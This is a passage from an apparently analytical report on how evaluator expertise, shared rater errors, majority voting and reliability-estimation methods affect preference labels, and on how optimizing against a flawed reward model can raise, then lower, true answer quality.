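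Raters' backgrounds affect their scores more when the raters are untrained. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019), Kang, Rubin and Kermad had 82 untrained raters judge 112 recordings from the TOEFL. The raters' backgrounds and social attitudes were associated with about 20% of the variation in their scores, and the strongest predictor was whether the rater was a native speaker of English. Brief online training greatly reduced these influences in a group chosen from the harshest and most lenient raters. Some of the change might have happened anyway, because people selected for extreme scores tend to be less extreme the next time. The leniency in Winke and colleagues' study also persisted after four hours of training, so training can't be relied on to remove every such bias.

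Exams in other school subjects allow a stricter test, because researchers can recruit raters who haven't studied the material. Suto and Nádas (2008), in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, asked five groups to mark a biology exam for secondary-school students. Each group had seven to nine members, who practised and had their accuracy checked before marking 50 answers to each of 23 questions. Experienced examiners gave exactly the same mark as the principal examiner 94% of the time. The figure was 92% for biology teachers who had never marked exams, 89% for biology graduates, 88% for graduates in other subjects and 87% for people with no university education.

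The people without a degree disagreed with the principal examiner more than twice as often as the experienced examiners did, 13% of the time against 6%. Thirteen of the questions needed only simple marking, such as looking for a particular word, and everyone marked them almost perfectly, so most of the difference came from the other ten. If the marks on the thirteen simple questions had been perfect, the disagreement rate on the other ten would have been about 14% for the experienced examiners and 30% for the people without a degree.

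A marker's highest level of education in any subject predicted accuracy better than education in biology, and both predicted it better than teaching or marking experience. Suto and Nádas think the main skill is following the mark scheme as its writer intended. This helps to explain how people with little biology could do so well, since they could look up what a correct answer contained. Given the mark scheme "3,000 dollars; three of the twelve months fall in this year", somebody who knows no accounting could mark the insurance question too. People who write preference labels often have no mark scheme, and one may not exist for a new question.

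Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006), in *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, found a similar pattern in an English exam taken by 14-year-olds. They trained 17 English graduates, 16 trainee teachers, 15 teachers and nine experienced markers, who all then marked the work of the same 98 pupils. For the exam as a whole, the graduates' marks correlated with the chief marker's at 0.89 on average, and the experienced markers' at 0.92. The groups did not differ significantly on the general reading and writing tasks. On the Shakespeare reading task, though, the graduates averaged 0.78 and the experienced markers 0.86, and the gap was smaller on the Shakespeare writing task.

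Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that the Shakespeare tasks depended on what teachers cover in class and that the marking criteria could not list every acceptable answer, so markers had to know what to expect from a pupil who had taken the course. The graduates also differed widely from one another, which their average does not show. On the Shakespeare writing task, their correlations with the chief marker ranged from 0.53 to 0.84, while those of the experienced markers ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. The best graduates therefore agreed with the chief marker almost as closely as the best experienced markers did, but hiring a graduate without a test was much riskier.

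Selection may explain some of the experienced markers' steadiness. Royal-Dawson and Baird note that exam boards rehire reliable markers and drop poor ones, so markers with long careers can be more accurate even if experience didn't make them so.

### Judging work in pairs

Comparative judgement, a method used in education, closely resembles preference labeling. Raters decide which of two pieces of work is better, without scoring either one. After they have judged many pairs, a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry places all the work on a single scale. Raters don't have to learn the scale, so the job might seem suitable for people with less expertise.

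Davis asked raters to listen to pairs of recordings and decide whether the two speakers deserved the same score or different ones. Davis expected this to make small differences easier to notice, but the raters told the speakers apart less well than when they scored the same recordings one at a time. Many said it was hard to remember the first recording while judging the second.

This is weak evidence against pairwise comparison of written outputs, because readers can look back at the page and preference evaluators decide which output is better, not whether the two are equal. But it shows that comparing isn't always easier than scoring. Two long answers on a difficult subject can also strain memory, particularly for someone who can't tell which details to remember.

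Davis also found that when raters scored recordings one at a time, each score had a small but significant correlation with the rater's previous score, as if raters were partly comparing each speaker with the one before.

The larger difficulty is that comparison removes the part of rating that seems easiest to teach. Attali's trainees probably learned where the boundaries between scores lay, which evaluators don't need to know when they compare two pieces of work. They still need to recognize which piece is better, and the trainees differed most from one another in this ability. Comparative judgement also often lacks the kind of detailed mark scheme that allowed Suto and Nádas's non-biologists to mark biology.

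### Novices at rating, not at English

Most of this evidence concerns people who were new to rating, or had done less of it than others, but already had much of the knowledge that the tests measured, so it does not show that expertise hardly matters. Attali's trainees had never scored essays professionally, but they had been reading and writing English all their lives. The new raters in Bijani's study were English teachers. In the study of 1,329 American raters, everyone had a four-year degree and had passed a qualifying test.

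In the accounting example, the counterpart of a language-test rater with no grading experience would be an accountant who has never graded anyone's work. The person who picks the polished answer because she doesn't know accrual accounting is more like an essay rater who can't read English. None of the language-test studies included such a rater, presumably because the result would be obvious. The studies therefore support hiring accountants without grading experience, showing them scored examples and testing them on pairs with known answers, but not hiring fluent readers who know no accounting.

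Screening also makes expertise look less important in the data, an effect that statisticians call restriction of range. Suppose that expertise and accuracy have a correlation of r among everyone who might apply to be a rater. An organization then hires people whose expertise varies less, with a standard deviation that is a fraction u of the applicants'. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among the people hired is:

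r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.6 between expertise and accuracy among the applicants means that expertise accounts for 36% of the variation in accuracy. If the people hired vary only a third as much in expertise, the correlation among them falls to 0.24, and expertise accounts for 6%. Expertise still improves each person's accuracy as much as before, but a researcher who studied only the people hired could easily conclude that it was unimportant.

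The large American study is especially open to this problem. It estimated the effects of experience and education only among raters who had qualified, and it adjusted for their scores on the qualifying test. If a degree or earlier experience had helped someone to pass, that benefit would not appear in the results. The finding that raters accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy therefore partly reflects how well the program had screened and trained them.

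Thirty of the 48 trainees in Attali's experiment failed the entrance test used to screen raters, even though they were native speakers and most had degrees. The pass mark could have been set differently, and a longer course might have helped some of them pass. The newcomers who scored the remaining essays closely matched experienced raters, but they were only the 14 who passed and stayed. Attali did not ask the 30 who failed to score those essays, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well they would have done.

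The raters also had help that is hard to provide for open-ended work. All the essays in Attali's study answered the same question, so the 20 training essays showed the newcomers just the kind of essay they would score next. Attali notes that working raters must apply their training to new questions, and that the experiment did not test whether these newcomers could. An evaluator who labels a chatbot's answers may go from a question about insurance premiums to one about drug interactions within a few minutes, with no scored examples of either.

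## Random error and systematic error in judgments

More labels can make up for an evaluator's random errors, which vary independently from one judgment to the next and average out, but not for systematic errors, which recur in the same direction. A tired accountant who sometimes clicks on the wrong answer makes random errors. Someone who believes that an expense is whatever the company paid this year makes the same error on every question about a prepayment.

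Suppose each judgment of how much better answer B is than answer A equals the true margin, plus a fixed error b, plus random error with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n judgments then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

With b = 1 and σ = 2, this comes to 5 for one judgment, 2 for four judgments and 1.04 for a hundred. Adding judgments shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first at 1.

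Whether extra labels reduce an error also depends on who supplies them. A rater who has misread the instructions will repeat the mistake however often she judges, but if other raters have misread them in different ways, their mistakes partly cancel. The testing organization ETS lists both erratic judgment and differing interpretations of the scoring guide as "inconsistency" in its table of common rater errors. Asking the same rater again helps with erratic judgment, but only asking other raters helps with a personal misreading. Neither corrects a misconception that most of the available raters share.

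### Majority votes

The best-known result about pooling judgments is the jury theorem, published by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

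Five raters who are each right 65% of the time produce a correct majority when three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ = 0.76

With 101 such raters, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. If each rater is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time with five raters and about 16% of the time with 101. A larger panel makes the answer most raters lean towards more certain to win, whether or not it is correct.

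The theorem requires raters to be right more than 50% of the time on each question, so it isn't enough for a developer to check that they score above 50% overall. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on easy questions, which make up two-thirds of the total, and 35% of the time on hard ones. Their average accuracy is 75%. The last two rows of the table compare them with raters who are right 75% of the time on every question.

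| Accuracy of each rater | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% on every question | 65% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 45% on every question | 45% | 41% | 16% |
| 75% on every question | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 95% on easy questions, 35% on hard ones | 75% | 74% | 67% |

In the last row, voting makes the labels worse. The larger panel gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong, whereas a single rater would get a third of the hard ones right. On a typical hard question, 101 raters split about 66 to 35 in favor of the wrong answer. Raters who are right 65% of the time would produce the same split in favor of the right answer, so a developer without an answer key can't tell the two situations apart.

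In a legal example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may judge guilt correctly in most cases but be wrong more often than right when a lying witness seems honest. If votes are independent once the circumstances of the question are fixed, larger groups still do better under a weaker condition than Condorcet's. Questions on which voters are 55% accurate must be at least as common as questions on which they are 45% accurate, and the same must hold for 65% and 35% and every other pair of accuracies that adds up to 100%. The raters in the last row don't meet this condition, because they are 35% accurate on a third of the questions and 65% accurate on none.

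### Shared misconceptions

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook or because an answer's wording misleads them all. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption fails when jurors' votes depend on the facts of the case only through something they share, such as the evidence presented in court. If that evidence would mislead careful jurors in one case out of ten, even a very large jury will be right at most 90% of the time.

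Shared errors are hard to notice in a small panel. Suppose that 20% of questions trigger a misconception that all raters hold, and that on the rest each rater is independently right about 81% of the time. Overall, each rater is right 65% of the time and a panel of five 76% of the time, the same as in the first row of the table. But a panel of 101 of these raters is right only 80% of the time, and no larger panel can do better. A developer who had tested only single raters and panels of five against known answers would have had no warning of this limit.

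Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of votes. If k evaluators' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. This can never exceed 1/ρ. In the example just given, ρ is 0.46, so the limit is about 2.2 votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine model judges from seven model families. The judges answered questions about what a reader can infer from a short text, 1,000 from each of three datasets, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They all gave the same answer on 319 questions, and about 9% of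 those answers were wrong.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, because weaker judges that made the same errors could outvote it. Some of the answers counted as shared errors may not be wrong, since the reference answers are themselves majority votes and a third of the questions were those on which the human annotators disagreed most, but that would not explain why the judges departed from the human majority on the same questions.

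A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. The formula describes how much an average varies, which may not closely track accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labeling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. It estimates that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every judge in it. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt, but far less than an independent judge would have. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder case, in which ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

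### Expertise as a noise scale

Most mathematical models of preference learning treat expertise as a lack of noise. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) gives a particularly flexible version. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with r as true quality and replaces the noise scale s with its reciprocal, a reliability factor β that depends on both the evaluator and the pair being compared. When β = 0, the evaluator is guessing. An accountant might have a high β for two answers about insurance premiums and a low one for two answers about drug interactions.

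Under this model, a developer can compensate for an evaluator's incompetence by buying more labels. When two answers are close in quality, the information in each label is proportional to β², so a novice with half an expert's β must supply four times as many labels for an equally precise estimate. The novice is still cheaper if each of their labels costs less than a quarter as much as an expert's.

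Because β is never negative, the model can describe a novice as a noisier expert, but not as someone who is confidently wrong. If the correct answer in a pair is one point better and evaluators choose it only 35% of the time, the formula would need a β of log(0.35/0.65), or −0.62. If β can't go below zero, the closest fit is zero, which treats these evaluators as guessers whose labels cancel out, even though their labels consistently favor the worse answer.

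In simulation, knowing which evaluator is an expert can greatly improve training. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four evaluators, each reliable about a different range of behavior, and used their labels to train programs that control simple simulated bodies. On a walking task, choosing an evaluator at random for each comparison gave an average final reward of 259, while always choosing the one with the highest β gave 890. On a pole-balancing task the figures were 396 and 756, but with five runs and standard deviations above 300, that difference is much less certain. The selection procedure was given the true β values, so the experiment doesn't show how a developer could obtain them.

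### Estimating who is right

Several methods estimate each evaluator's reliability from the labels alone. The oldest in common use is a model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, which gives each evaluator a table of error rates. It starts with an estimate of the correct answers, for example by majority vote. It then estimates each evaluator's error rates as if those answers were correct, and estimates the answers again using the error rates to weight the votes. It repeats these last two steps until the estimates settle.

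When two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, an evaluator of accuracy p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose one evaluator that is 90% accurate chooses B, and two that are each 60% accurate choose A. The weights are 2.20 for B and 0.41 + 0.41 for A, so B wins despite having fewer votes, and it is correct with a probability of 80%. An evaluator with an accuracy below 50% gets a negative weight, so its vote counts toward the answer it did not choose.

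This works well if the first estimate of the answers is mostly right. If the accountant joins the three evaluators who share the wrong belief about expenses, and disagrees with them on three questions out of five, the three still form the majority on every question. The method therefore estimates their accuracy at 100% and the accountant's at 40%. In the next round, it counts the accountant's vote as evidence against the answer the accountant chose. The method cannot correct this error from the labels, because swapping the two answers on every question and reversing everyone's reliability would explain the labels equally well.

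*Crowd-PrefRL* replaces the alternating steps with a single calculation based on how the evaluators' votes vary together. A vote for the first output counts as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. If errors are independent and each output is equally likely to be better, evaluators with accuracies p and q have an expected covariance of (2p − 1)(2q − 1). This is 0.48 for accuracies of 90% and 80%, and 0.04 for two evaluators at 60%. The method can therefore identify good evaluators by their agreement with one another. It takes its weights from the leading eigenvector of the covariance table, which is roughly the set of individual weights that best reproduces the table.

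Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, assume that errors are independent and that most evaluators judge by the true goal. They tested the method on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15, whose members mostly had error rates between 15% and 40%. It beat a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points, and the advantage was larger when members differed more in reliability. But evaluators who share a misconception also agree with one another, and the method would score that agreement as skill.

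The method can sometimes detect that a crowd contains two groups that disagree. When 11 simulated evaluators rewarded a hopping robot for speed and four rewarded it for height, the weights separated the groups early in training. The separation disappeared once the robot had learned to do both, since the groups no longer disagreed. Even when the method separates the groups, it can't identify which one is competent, and the four evaluators in the minority might be the only experts.

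*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) addresses the flaw in the noise-scale model by allowing reliability to be negative. Its method learns a reward model and one trust value per evaluator at the same time. It keeps an evaluator's labels when trust is positive, ignores them when trust is near zero, and inverts them when trust is negative. It doesn't need two evaluators to label the same pair.

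Reversing the reward model and every trust value together leaves all the predicted labels unchanged, so the method needs a way to choose between the two versions. It starts with equal trust in every evaluator and a reward model that scores everything the same. The first training step therefore follows the majority, and later steps reinforce that choice. With three reliable evaluators and one who consistently preferred the worse behavior, the learned reward had the correct direction in all 200 runs. It was reversed in all 200 runs when only one evaluator was reliable and the other three were consistently wrong.

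The gains were large when most evaluators were reliable. In one task, a simulated robot arm sweeps an object into a target, and one of the four evaluators was always wrong. The method succeeded about 85% of the time, about twice as often as the best rival, which filters out suspicious labels. Training on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time. A consistently wrong evaluator was often more useful than a guesser. With 500 comparisons on a walking task, two reliable evaluators, two guessers and one consistently wrong evaluator gave a final reward of 533. Replacing the wrong evaluator with a third guesser reduced the reward to 263.

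Human novices are unlikely to make errors that are so easy to correct. The raters who are 95% accurate on easy questions and 35% accurate on hard ones would earn positive trust overall, so the method would treat their labels on the hard questions as reliable. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that one trust value per evaluator can't capture expertise that varies with context. Separate trust values for hard questions would not be enough either, because most raters are wrong on those questions and the method would follow the majority.

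### An outside source of truth

*REALM* handles an unreliable majority better, apparently because it has another source of information. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tune a language model on questions with a fixed set of K answers. They assume that evaluator i gives the language model's answer with some probability and otherwise guesses:

P(label y) = wᵢ × P_model(y) + (1 − wᵢ)/K

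The method learns the weight wᵢ for each evaluator along with the language model. With two answers, its formula has the same form as Cai and Li's for attentiveness, so it also has no term for an evaluator who reliably picks the wrong answer.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on labels from real crowdworkers, in pools that combined the workers who agreed most and least with reference answers. On Wikipedia comments that might contain personal attacks, the smaller of two language models reached 93.5% accuracy with the method, compared with 91.6% with Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% with a majority vote. The method they tested made almost no difference on a dataset whose raters were all similarly good. Workers in the combined pools varied more than an ordinary workforce would, so the gains would probably be smaller with ordinary workers.

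One simulation used two-answer questions about everyday physics. One evaluator was right 90% of the time and the other two were each right only 10% of the time, far worse than guessing. Each question had a label from just one of them. The largest language model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary training on these labels and 76% with *REALM*, close to the 78% it reached with perfect labels. When all three evaluators labeled every question, a medium-sized model reached 65% with *REALM*, 39% with a majority vote and 35% with Dawid and Skene's method.

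The labels alone could not identify the lone evaluator as the reliable one. The language model could probably already answer many of the questions correctly, so early in training its answers matched the reliable evaluator's more often and it gave the others little weight. The timing supports this explanation. When the weights adjusted too slowly, the medium-sized model's accuracy on these questions fell from 66% to about 41% because it had been trained on the bad labels first. This correction is possible only when the model is more accurate on the subject than most of its evaluators. Ghiasvand and colleagues also warn that reliability is hardest to estimate when there are two possible answers, which is the form preference labels take. On the physics questions, the estimated reliability of the 90% accurate evaluator was only 0.28.

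A sample of questions with trusted answers is a more dependable reference point. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use one to correct a model judge that looks for failures in another model's outputs. Human labels on a small sample show how often the judge catches real failures and how often it flags good outputs. If the judge catches 60% of failures, wrongly flags 10% of good outputs, and flags 25% of outputs overall, the true failure rate is (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 30%.

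Shen and colleagues estimate all three rates together, using the human labels to constrain the judge's error rates. This reduced the squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence, so that the error rates could differ between groups, reduced it by up to about 30% relative to the best competing method. The correction works even when the judge's errors are systematic, as long as the human labels are right. But it corrects only the overall rate and doesn't identify which outputs the judge got wrong, which a developer would need to know to correct preference labels.

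### Rater effects in automated essay scorers

Testing companies encountered this problem in training data before chatbot developers did. An automated essay scorer learns to predict the scores that human raters gave to a set of essays. In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) note that people rarely examine the quality of those human ratings. Using data from a large writing assessment, they found that an automated scorer may reproduce rater effects such as severity and centrality (a tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale).

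If raters score every essay half a point too low, plus some random error, a scorer that minimizes its squared error on enough essays will learn to predict the true score minus half a point. The random error largely disappears because nothing in the essays predicts it, but the scorer learns the half-point error because it applies to every essay. The scorer can therefore look better than the raters because it scores consistently, even though it is just as harsh.

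Centrality shrinks the differences between scores. Suppose raters on a scale from 1 to 6 move every score halfway towards the midpoint of 3.5. An essay that deserves a 6 gets 4.75 and one that deserves a 5 gets 4.25, so a scorer trained on these ratings would put the essays in the right order but halve the gap between them. Neither centrality nor uniform severity does much harm when the task is to choose the better of two outputs. A rater's preference for long words can do more harm, because word length is visible in the essay and the scorer can learn to reward it.

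## What optimization does to an evaluator's errors

An automated essay scorer that rewards long words does little harm until writers start using them to raise their scores. Preference training similarly shifts a model's answers toward whatever the evaluator rewards. How much the answers improve depends on how closely the evaluator's judgments track quality and on what else influences those judgments.

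### From accuracy to gain

Suppose a language model writes many answers to one question. Quality and the evaluator's judgments both vary along normal, or bell-shaped, curves. They are jointly normal with a correlation of c, and both are in standard deviations from the average. Each answer's quality then has two parts:

quality = c × judgment + remainder

The remainder averages zero and is independent of the judgment, so picking the answer with the highest judgment raises the first part and leaves the remainder's average at zero. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so picking the best-judged of 100 answers raises quality by an average of 2.51c standard deviations.

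The evaluator's accuracy on random pairs of answers determines c. For any pair, the difference in quality and the difference in judgment also have a correlation of c, and the evaluator is right when the two differences have the same sign. To find how often that happens, draw two lines through the center of a round cloud of normally distributed points, with an angle θ between them whose cosine is c. A random point's positions along the two lines are normal with a correlation of c. Their signs differ only if the point lands in one of two wedges, which together fill θ/π of the circle. The accuracy a is therefore 1 − θ/π, which rearranges to

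c = sin(π(a − 1/2))

The last column of the table shows how many answers a perfect evaluator would have to choose from to get the same gain.

| Accuracy on random pairs | Correlation c | Gain from best of 100 | Equivalent choice by a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.78 | best of about 3 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.47 | best of about 9 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 2.03 | best of about 30 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.39 | best of about 70 |
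| 100% | 1.00 | 2.51 | best of 100 |

Early improvements in accuracy help the most. Going from 50% (guessing) to 60% adds 0.78 standard deviations, while going from 90% to 100% adds only 0.12. On these assumptions, an evaluator only slightly better than chance is well worth having, as long as there are many answers to choose from.

The accuracy has to be measured on random pairs of the model's own answers, because testing on pairs of excellent and terrible answers will overstate c, and testing on near-ties will understate it.

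The correlation c also has to reflect the error that remains after averaging. Suppose an evaluator is 60% accurate purely because of random error. The variance of that error is about 9.5 times the variance of quality. If 100 such evaluators judge every answer and a developer averages their judgments, this ratio falls to 0.095, c rises to 0.96, the panel is about 90% accurate, and its best-of-100 gain is 2.40. If all 100 evaluators instead make the same systematic error, c stays at 0.31 and the gain at 0.78. A reward model trained on many labels averages errors in much the same way, so a developer can't predict the gain from one evaluator's accuracy.

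### When optimization makes answers worse

An evaluator can also reward something other than quality. Suppose an evaluator scores each answer as 0.4 × quality + 0.6 × style, where quality and style are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.72, and their correlation with quality is 0.4/0.72, or 0.55. Choosing the best-scored of 100 answers therefore raises quality by 1.39. Style rises more, by about 2.1, but the developer still gets much better answers.

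Now suppose that more stylish answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.8 between style and quality. The covariance between score and quality becomes 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.8, or −0.08, and the standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.37. The correlation between score and quality is now −0.22, so choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers lowers quality by about 0.54. The evaluator applies the same weights in both cases, but its accuracy on random pairs drops from 69% to 43%. With these weights, choosing the highest-scoring answer lowers quality whenever the correlation between style and quality is below −2/3.

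Style and quality can conflict. In a short answer, a graceful introduction leaves less room for the calculation. A language model may also write most fluently about a common misconception, because it has read so many versions of it. Training can create the conflict too. Early on, a model may be able to improve its prose and its accounting together, but after it has made the easy improvements, the remaining ways to raise its score may improve one and worsen the other. The preferences of an evaluator who was 69% accurate on the starting model's answers could then make the model worse.

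*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar threshold for evaluators who approve or reject single answers. Let J be the share of correct answers the evaluator approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves. In the paper's mathematical model of reinforcement learning, training eliminates wrong answers if J is positive and leaves only wrong answers if J is negative. If J is zero, the trained model's accuracy drifts without improving.

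An evaluator can be right more often than not and still have a negative J. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct, and the evaluator approves 70% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which are more polished. Its verdicts are right 65% of the time, mainly because most answers are correct and it approves most of them. But J is −0.1, so training on its verdicts would make wrong answers more common.

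### How gold reward rises and falls

The jointly normal model doesn't allow for gains that later reverse. If c is positive, choosing from more answers always helps, even if only a little. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a learned score that equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of gold reward:

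variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

For the purely random evaluator who is 60% accurate, this fraction is 0.095. The best of 100 answers would look 8.1 standard deviations better than average but be only 0.78 better. Despite this gap, the developer never loses by optimizing further.

In their experiments, however, gold reward eventually fell. The reward model that supplied the gold reward had 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the labels for testing. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, and then optimized a language model's answers against each one. Gold reward followed different curves for the two methods of optimization:

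best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. α reflects how quickly gold reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which means choosing from about 150 answers. The gain would return to zero at a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million answers, so a developer using best-of-N would be unlikely to lose all of it. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance,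 or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

The formulas are empirical, but the best-of-N formula also held beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the language model could move further from its starting point before gold reward declined. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels gave a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same labels made no difference. A KL penalty made gold reward level off earlier but didn't increase it at any given KL divergence, so the penalty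 worked like stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in the labeled pairs, for example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimization then produces answers so long that added length no longer makes them better.

### How far more labels go

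Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues propose one in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The rule follows from a fact about normal curves. The best of n independent draws lies at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and gets close to that figure when n is very large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Even someone who interpreted the labels perfectly could find nothing better among them than the best of 2M draws, so the gain has a ceiling of about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. The KL limit sets another ceiling. Choosing the best of N answers uses a KL divergence of about log N, so a limit of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers and a gain of at most √(2K). Whichever ceiling is lower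 applies.

The full theorem also accounts for only some of the labeled answers being relevant to a new question. It implies a developer should let K grow in step with log M. A tighter limit leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a looser one risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of gold reward and trained much smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each smaller model, they found the peak gold reward from choosing among up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest models and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. Curves in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. The experiment therefore establishes that returns diminish very quickly more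 firmly than it establishes the square root.

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling the 300,000 would raise it by less than 3%.

The pattern held under heavy random noise. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, the √(log M) curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted the noisy results very slightly better. A good fit shows only that the curve kept its shape, so noise may still have lowered the gains.

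The reversals were the least damaging kind, because the better answer in each pair was still more likely to win. An evaluator with the same error rate could do much worse if its errors were systematic. If a systematic error made 33.6% of its judgments wrong, and quality and judgment were jointly normal, c would be 0.49. Choosing the best of 100 answers would then bring a gain of 1.24 instead of 2.51, and more labels from the same source would not increase it.

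### Whose quality the gold reward measures

Both sets of experiments treat the labeling model's scores as true quality, so they measure learning from a fully competent evaluator rather than the harm an incompetent one does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not capture a separate source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

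Suppose a researcher uses the scores of the evaluator who gives style a weight of 0.6 as the gold reward, and quality and style have a correlation of −0.8. Choosing the answer with the highest gold reward out of 100 would raise gold reward by 2.51 standard deviations, so the experiment would look like a complete success even though quality would have fallen by 0.54 standard deviations.

Collecting new labels as training proceeds can reduce overoptimization, but it corrects an evaluator's own mistakes no better than a larger set of labels would. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold reward, if α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances sum to d. The gain comes from training the reward model on the kinds of answers the language model now writes. If the evaluator wrongly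 believes that an expense is whatever the company paid this year, the new labels will train the reward model to score the new answers by that belief too.

### Label accuracy and the trained system

Results from experiments with real training don't always match the accuracy table, so hiring the most accurate evaluators available may not be enough.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. For each pair of video clips, 50 people chose the better example of the task, and the majority choice became the label. An oracle also labeled pairs, without error, using the task's true reward function. In the first round, people and the oracle judged the same clips. The table shows how often their labels matched and how well the resulting walkers performed, as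 a share of the performance achieved by training directly on the true reward.

| Task | First-round labels that matched | After first round: crowd / oracle | After last round: crowd / oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After one round, the crowd's labels produced better walkers than the oracle's on every task, even though up to 42% of the crowd's labels were wrong. The two running policies performed most alike, even though their labels matched least often. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd did well because people could declare a tie. The oracle never declared one in that round, so it recorded a preference even between two almost equally useless movements.

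The advantage disappeared later. The crowd and the oracle produced about equally good walkers over the whole period up to the last round of labels, but after that the oracle's were better, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide a walker once it comes close to the target behavior. People also agreed with one another more in the final rounds than at the beginning, so measuring their agreement would not have revealed the problem.

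This is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. There were only three tasks, and the first-round scores come from a very early stage, when even the walker trained on the true reward had probably learned little about running. Across all the rounds, standing had the lowest share of matching labels and the largest final gap. But the experiment shows that a label-matching rate from the start of training can be a poor guide to results at the end.

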